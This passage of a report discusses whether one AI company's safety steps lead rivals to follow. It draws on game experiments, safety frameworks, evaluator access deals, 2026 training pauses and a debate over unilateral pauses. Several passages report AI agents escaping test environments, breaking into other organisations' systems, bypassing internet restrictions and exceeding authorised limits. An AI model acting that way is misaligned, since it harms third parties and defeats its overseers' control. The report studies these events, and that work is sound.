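| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more careless as the number of players rose, and the gap between the two models was much larger than any difference between group sizes. The researchers say they cannot isolate an effect of group size, partly because the payoffs changed with the number of players. If every company was safe, each earned a third of a unit per round in a race of three, earned nothing in a race of four, and lost a fifth of a unit in a race of five. The instructions also grew longer, and there was no two-player version with matching payoffs for comparison.

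These two models may also be a poor choice for studying how rivals respond to one another. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move provided 48% of the program's predictive weight for human players, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. If players barely react to one another, adding more of them cannot show whether one careful company would influence the rest.

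In the two-player races, the models differed widely from people and from one another. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The averages for seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but much of its play did not fit any of the common human patterns. A model whose average matches people's may still respond differently from them to a change in the game.

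The researchers varied a sentence in the models' instructions that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Varying the number of players changed that share by at most 11 points.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. When the researchers tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Larger models may do better, but a simulated race between language models is weak evidence about companies unless someone has checked that the models understand the game.

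### From volunteers to companies

An obvious weakness of all these experiments is that they paid little. Students in the German study earned about €15 for an hour and a half, while an AI company that delays a model may give up billions of dollars. Some of the results held when the reward changed. Isaac and his co-authors found similar behaviour in small groups whether students played for cash or grades, and three groups of 40 that played for cash contributed more than those that played for grades. Still, the cash players earned only about $20 each.

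Ten rounds may also be too few for players to learn that contributing lowers their own earnings. Isaac and his co-authors ran games of 40 and 60 rounds with groups of ten experienced players at a return of 0.30. Average contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8% in the 40-round games and from 51% to 19.2% in the single 60-round game. Contributions declined more slowly when more rounds lay ahead, so players were not just learning from experience at a fixed rate. They may have kept cooperating because there was still time to benefit from it. If so, developers that expect the race to end soon would have less reason to cooperate.

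The proportion of their money that students give is a poor forecast of what developers will spend on safety. Some people contribute because they enjoy giving or think it fair, and in groups of 100, between 15% and 20% of the students still gave everything in the last round. A company's managers may share those motives but also answer to investors. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the finding that contributions fall when the return does, are more useful because a company that cares about profit has at least as much reason as a student to respond to the return.

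The public goods games leave out competition. A player who contributes loses tokens but does not lose customers to the others, so the results apply better to safety research than to a pause in development. The race game includes competition but does not treat safety as a shared good. A setback harms only the company that took the risk, so players could not free ride on a rival's caution or suffer from a rival's accident. Neither kind of game includes a public that bears most of the risk but makes no decisions.

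An experiment closer to the decision facing an AI company would have people play a race game in groups of different sizes, with a risk that falls on everyone. One player could publicly commit to the safe option before the others choose. The researchers who ran the race experiment with human players would like to see tests of additions including commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns.

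## What happened when one AI company moved first

AI companies have several times taken a safety step before their rivals did, with far more at stake than participants have in an experiment. Their record is harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody can rerun the autumn of 2026 without one company's announcement, and because an accident or a government can lead several companies to take similar steps at once. The clearest sign of a response would be a rival that soon took a similar step, named the first company as its reason and had no other pressing reason to act, but few episodes come close to that.

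### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic wrote that the scheme would oblige it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The policy placed little burden on Anthropic at first, because the company put its models of the time at the second level, where it could still train and sell them.

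OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its policy. Google DeepMind followed with its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, five months after OpenAI. Both used the same basic design, in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and ties safeguards to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has compared the companies' policies and in December 2025 updated its list of the elements they share.

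Both rivals had other reasons to publish. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to publish such documents. METR, then called ARC Evals, was also urging developers to adopt such policies. California has since required large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a company that publishes one now may simply be obeying the law.

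The summits can explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind published something, but they don't explain as well why both chose a design so close to Anthropic's. Anthropic's example probably influenced that choice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described one way such copying happens. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have named a practice, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If Amodei is right, competition for staff gives a developer a self-interested reason to match a rival's safety work instead of free riding on it. But Amodei is not a neutral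 source, and the method works only for practices that recruits can see and care about.

### Promises that depend on rivals

All three companies also account for their rivals' behaviour in their frameworks. Anthropic wrote in the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

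OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

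Anthropic's argument that the added risk is small holds only if the rival is very dangerous. Suppose a careless rival has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and weaker safeguards would raise Anthropic's own independent risk from 5% to 10%. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster would rise from 33.5% to 37%. That is 3.5 percentage points, most of the five that Anthropic would add if it were the only developer. If the rival's risk were 90%, the increase would be only half a point.

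These clauses are also one-sided, since they allow a company to lower its safeguards when a rival is careless but do not require it to raise them when a rival is careful. One reckless developer could therefore weaken the whole group's safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the reckless developer limits the damage, but the least careful company can still influence everyone else's standard.

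In the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 29-month-old pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition has some logic, since a pause by the leading developer delays the frontier by no more than its lead. But it never requires a company that is level with its rivals to pause, so if every developer adopted it, a close race would not slow at all. The change brought Anthropic, which had moved first, closer to the conditional terms its rivals had already published.

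### Outside evaluators inside the company

Another of Anthropic's steps affected one rival, and the effect is unusually easy to date. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. He also asked frontier developers to give outside evaluators continuing access to their systems, much like the access employees have. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this step.

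*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when other AI leaders responded to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman made that specific commitment.

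His promise is the clearest case of a rival responding to another company's step, because he referred to Amodei's proposal within hours. But making a promise takes little effort, and the two companies differed more in what they delivered.

On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team had six people. METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

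OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Apollo's team has the longest stated stay, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's access as "scoped".

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
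|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Systems | Broadly those open to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
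| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic may request removals in a few narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information |

The other three agreements are narrower or vaguer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which reminded Mowshowitz of contract work.

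Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's voluntary programme but argued that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), pointing out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two outside investigators. He called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

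Even the reduced programme gives outsiders much more time than they had before. After an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 working days between them. Six people working full time for four months would spend about 520. The number of days doesn't measure what they are allowed to see, but it suggests that OpenAI has gone well beyond its earlier practice.

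It is unclear how much of this increase came from Anthropic's example. OpenAI had already let investigators in during the summer, before Amodei's essay. In November, it linked the assessments to its commitments under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". Amodei's essay almost certainly explains the timing and wording of Altman's promise, but the accord, the lawsuit and the July incident are at least as likely as the essay to explain why OpenAI carried out part of it.

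Critics also question whether METR is independent enough for the role at either company. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that sceptics in the industry point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. If rivals distrust METR, its reports will do less to reassure them that Anthropic is holding back. That reassurance was the main benefit of such monitoring in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

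### Training pauses and a withheld model

Unlike admitting evaluators, slowing down can lose a company customers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI progress if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explicitly compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory.

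Three weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a slowdown of its own. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August.

The July incident caused the pause. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the models might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when she wrote. If the promise did contribute to the pause, a framework that OpenAI had given up little to adopt in 2023 led it to make a significant sacrifice more than two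 and a half years later.

Anthropic held back some of its work in the same period. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. This was not necessarily a response to OpenAI, since both companies had recent accidents of their own to deal with. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

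OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) had bypassed internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

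These steps probably cost OpenAI a lot. Altman also said in September that the company would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work left and could do it better as a private company. But if OpenAI had carried on, it would have borne some of the harm itself. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers faces lawsuits and wary customers, and it cannot easily sell a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI therefore had more private reason to pause than the developer in the opening example.

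No other developer is known to have announced a training pause because OpenAI had. The closest case was Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### What rivals released during the pauses

New models continued to appear. In the table, the dates up to September come from press reports at the time, and the later entries come from Mowshowitz and from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

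| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | DeepSeek | An experimental version of V4 Flash |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, at first to selected customers |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, announced with restricted access |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Four Gemini 4 models, the last of them Neon |
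| By about 19 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By about 19 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

It is too early to tell from release dates whether the pauses changed nothing or led rivals to rush to take advantage of them. A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then trains it further on particular skills and behaviour, tests it, and offers it to customers in stages. These steps take months. OpenAI was already describing the risks of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, so a pause announced on 18 August did not stop that model from being built. Google's autumn models must also have been well under way before OpenAI paused. If a rival sped up or slowed down in response, most of the effect would appear in models released in 2027.

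On the day of Astra's launch, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while because of the August slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later.

The previous gap, between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, was slightly under two months. The later gap was about three weeks longer. A short pause might cause a difference of roughly that size, but two intervals are far too few to show that it did. Nolan also reported that US officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, which may have made the earlier gap unusually short.

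The shelved model's planned release date gives a better estimate of the delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra by about 19 November. If GPT-6.2 does at least as much as GPT-6.1 would have done, customers waited at most about seven weeks for the improvement, and they could buy improved models from Anthropic and Google in the meantime. Shelving GPT-6.1 may still have prevented harm from that model, a benefit that does not depend on delaying other developers. It does depend on whether OpenAI had fixed the fault by November.

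### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. This is the restraint that best fits the definition of a step taken alone. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported. If that is accurate, the delay, unlike the summer's pauses, cannot be explained as a repair.

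Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. According to Freedom Bunker, it put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Claude Fable 5.2, like OpenAI's releases after its pauses, had reached customers earlier in the autumn, so Anthropic paused releases only after its latest model was on sale.

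Under another rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants US law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic had already taken many of his proposed measures and encouraged others to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

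As of early December, it is too soon to say whether any rival will follow. OpenAI recently published a record of its base models' perplexity, but it did so before Amodei's second essay appeared, so it was not responding to the announcement of the delay. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means progress. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI offered the measure as a possible aid to pacing frontier AI development. Publishing such figures makes it easier for others to notice if a company speeds up.

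Anthropic had also been under public pressure to act on its words. Berkowitz reported that on the night of Amodei's first essay, the former Trump official David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, people would know they had only wanted rules that protected their own position. The delay partly meets that challenge, which may have made it worth more to Anthropic's reputation.

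### How long a leader stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured how long companies hold the lead in capability. In its 2026 data, the median stay in first place was about seven weeks, which gives an estimate of how long one company's pause can delay progress at the frontier.

Suppose a median leader stops all progress on the day it takes the lead, while its rivals keep to their schedules. The rivals would have overtaken it within about seven weeks even if it had kept improving, so they will pass its frozen model by then at the latest. Stopping therefore delays the capabilities it was about to reach by at most about seven weeks, or about three and a half weeks if it stops halfway through its time in the lead.

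Larger groups of developers can delay frontier progress for longer. In Epoch's data, open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the leading closed ones. Amodei has estimated that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

| Who stops | Who catches up | Approximate limit on the delay |
|---|---|---|
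| The leader | Another frontier developer | 7 weeks |
| Every developer of closed models | Developers of open models | 4 months |
| Every US developer | Chinese developers | 6 to 12 months |

The last two rows overlap because Chinese startups make most of the best open models. The figures differ partly because Epoch's is a typical lag and Amodei's is close to a maximum. The most recent evidence supports a longer lag for the very best models. Mowshowitz wrote in November that no open model was yet in the same class as Claude Fable. Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports the model's abilities and risks, more than five months earlier, on 9 June.

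The four-month limit may be too low, because developers of open models learn partly from the published methods and outputs of closed ones. The seven-week figure is a median, so half of all leaders stay in front for longer. It also comes from a ranking of released models, which leaves out any further lead a company has with models it has not released. When two models are nearly equal, small measurement errors may also change which one ranks first.

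November's models were nearly equal. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. Mowshowitz put that 1 point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 behind Claude Fable 5.2. On Epoch's index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level. Anthropic's six weeks may therefore delay only Anthropic, unless its unreleased models are further ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, which is clearly true for Anthropic's own position.

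The median leader keeps first place for about 49 days, which also helps explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself while asking for a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. A developer that had to wait 60 days after training its best model before using it for research would often lose the lead before it could start.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

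The accord brought in companies that Anthropic's example alone had not, such as Meta, which was not among the four developers whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. No Chinese developer signed. The signatories agreed only to measures that require little of them and leave their relative positions unchanged. They accepted no limit on speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from the accord.

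Some critics would distrust even a stronger agreement among the same companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to letting a few powerful developers from one country agree on shared standards and limits. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said that until companies made their measures firm and public, outside auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided" and "company-controlled".

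OpenAI's evaluator programme illustrates her concern. On 12 September, Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access, while the accord asks only for independent assessment of a company's safety controls. When OpenAI announced its narrower agreements in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. A joint promise can give a company that had promised more an easier standard to meet, even if it raises the standard for companies that had promised nothing.

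## The dispute over whether one company should stop alone

In the second half of 2026, researchers, bloggers and employees of AI companies argued in public about whether a safety-minded developer should stop training frontier models while its rivals continue. Most of them would prefer all developers to slow down together. They disagree about what one company should do without such an agreement, and their answers depend on a few unknown numbers.

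### Changing who leads

In a June 2026 essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic argued against stopping alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation the world lacks. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

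The company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It had in mind several well-funded developers in several countries, each able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

In its argument, Anthropic assumes that a less careful rival is close behind and would carry on regardless. It also assumes that one company's pause would do little to bring about a joint pause, but supporters of stopping alone dispute this.

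The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, dismissed the offer as "cost-free" rhetoric. He predicted that Anthropic would rush ahead and use the least cautious developers as its justification. Marcus was right that the offer required no sacrifice as long as nobody could verify a pause. But in November Anthropic announced a six-week delay in pretraining without waiting for its rivals, which counts against his prediction.

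In the essay announcing that delay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause by Anthropic or the United States without China, and believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Anthropic would know it had to stop.

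### Building a lead to spend on safety

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a longer case in *Against SURA*. He coined "SURA" to stand for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies must stop, their worried employees must quit and their governments must restrict AI, whatever anyone else does. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander objects that this view has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

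Alexander supports a joint pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue he published in March 2026, one speaker proposes that America and China negotiate a pause and monitor each other's data centres. The other speaker keeps replying that America cannot pause alone, although the first has already agreed that a unilateral pause would not work.

His second choice, part of a fallback he calls Plan C, is a pause among the companies that take safety most seriously. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises the plan from a critic's point of view. The safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up. With an eight-month lead, for example, they could spend seven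 months on safety and still release first.

If the safety-minded companies have already stopped, nobody is left to carry out this plan. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so he doesn't want to improve its chances by giving up the fallback.

Plan C works only if the companies keep a long enough lead, use it for safety work, and solve the problem in time. Alexander gave a very good version of the plan at least a 90% chance of working, but he put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% because he doesn't expect events to go that well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect a solution within a lead of six to twelve months.

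Even that lead is far longer than the seven weeks or so that the median leader stays in front, and closer to Amodei's upper estimate of US developers' lead over Chinese ones. The companies could therefore spend that much time only if every US developer near the frontier joined them, including those that Alexander considers less careful.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

On 3 November, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving proposed that a frontier developer announce that it was stopping all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. Its staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the developer would resume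 training.

A company that paused alone could define pausing in a way that fits its existing teams and disrupts less of its other work, whereas a negotiated pause needs a definition that suits every company. The company could then adjust its definition with other companies and governments to make it easier for them to join.

This plan limits what the company could lose. If no rival follows, a company that was ahead by more than the length of its pause will still be ahead when it resumes training. It will also have done extra alignment work, and its product staff will have kept improving its products. But a company that was level with its rivals would resume behind them.

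Irving also disputed the idea that companies would be more willing to promise to pause if others did than to pause unconditionally. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have paused, and guess at their strategy. Companies don't tend to act on such evidence, he argued. For example, if a rival announced that it had halted its largest training runs but kept hiring capability researchers, a company that had promised to match a pause could easily conclude that it didn't have to pause.

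Irving's own plan has a similar difficulty, because the company must judge whether others have responded. It will already have stopped by then, so hesitation would prolong the pause rather than prevent it. But investors and impatient staff would press the company to resume, and it might do so before its rivals had time to react.

The plan therefore depends on rivals responding within the few months a company can wait. Altman matched Amodei's promise on outside evaluators within hours, but no developer is known to have matched another's training pause.

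### Several companies that each think they are the careful one

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the reasoning behind Plan C. He said he had learned from Alexander's earlier essays to treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Alexander had also praised logical argument because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thought Plan C failed this test because any company could make the same argument, which amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore build it first.

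Felstead likewise noted that each developer may conclude that it should keep going because it believes it is more careful than its competitors, a belief that can be true of at most one of them.

Mowshowitz agreed with Alexander that the fallback would suffer if every safety-minded company and employee stopped. He thought more moderate versions of stopping would probably help, even if the race continued. He accepted that racing uses up valuable time, and he rejected the defence that someone else would build the technology anyway. In his response to Amodei, he wrote that Anthropic's presence at the frontier encourages rivals both to race and to copy its safety practices. He also wrote that Anthropic could still set an example from second place. A company that fell slightly behind might therefore lose less influence than Alexander fears.

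Alexander's reply to Buterin appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He accepted that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but did not think the better side should then surrender. He wrote that war is evil, but that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

Pace, who found Alexander's position deeply distasteful, answered with other analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company working on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's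 and "slightly smarter about safety".

Alexander's analogies assume that victory for the better side would be safe for everyone else. A Ukrainian victory does not carry a large risk of killing everybody, but Pace believes AI built by the more careful company might. The Mexican government can also stop both groups, so that analogy is a good argument for regulating every developer but less useful to a company whose rivals nobody can stop.

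### The employees' request for tools

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast the whole industry automates AI research, including technical methods and rules. They did not ask any company to stop. Mowshowitz pointed out that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down, because the letter only called for preparations.

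The signatories included 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind division. These were about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff, by a count based on LinkedIn profiles. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

This support suggests that leading developers see a common limit as less threatening than slowing down alone. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a strict limit, because endorsing the development of tools didn't require them to give anything up.

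Better tools would also make a pause by one company more useful. With a reliable way to check whether a data centre is training a frontier model, for instance, rivals could confirm the pause before deciding whether to follow. The developer would also have a clearer basis for deciding whether to resume.

### Whether rivals may legally agree to pause

Even if developers want to pause together, US antitrust law may be an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause as per se illegal because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing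 and releasing products.

He compared several versions of Alaga and Schuett's proposal, under which a failed safety test leads to a pause. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, whereas a formal agreement to pause carries much more. Developers could instead each sign a contract with a shared auditor that tests models and triggers pauses. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still restrict what the others could sell. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to last, but they would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

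A court might not accept safety as a justification. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Still, a company's lawyers might advise against risking years of litigation that could end in triple damages.

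New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty, and the agencies have opened a joint inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors. According to Felstead, the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

Until the law changes, a developer that pauses without consulting its rivals faces less legal risk than a group that agrees to pause together. Irving's plan could work without an agreement if rivals responded independently to a public announcement. But if the companies had privately settled the terms beforehand, a court might treat the pause as coordinated.

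### How much more likely a joint pause would have to be

Stopping alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but it may also make a joint pause more likely. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives an example that helps compare these two effects in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He imagines two countries racing to build AI far more capable than people. From one country's point of view, the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds the AI first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes.

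The country lowers the risk by rushing if its competitor also rushes, but rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50% if the competitor holds back. Each country may therefore do best by matching the other, which makes the race a "stag hunt" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Joint restraint can last in a stag hunt because neither side gains by abandoning it. Carlsmith warned that joint restraint fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger and rushes regardless.

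The same figures can describe a careful company and its less careful rival. Let *S* be the risk if the careful company stays in the race, *H* the risk if it hands over the lead, and *J* the risk after a joint pause. Let *p* be the chance of a joint pause if the careful company stays in the race, and *d* how much stopping raises that chance.

Without a joint pause, handing over the lead raises the risk from *S* to *H*. The expected cost of stopping is therefore (1 − *p*)(*H* − *S*). The expected benefit is *d*(*H* − *J*), because each additional chance of a joint pause replaces a risk of *H* with a risk of *J*. Stopping lowers the overall risk if

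*d* > (1 − *p*)(*H* − *S*)/(*H* − *J*)

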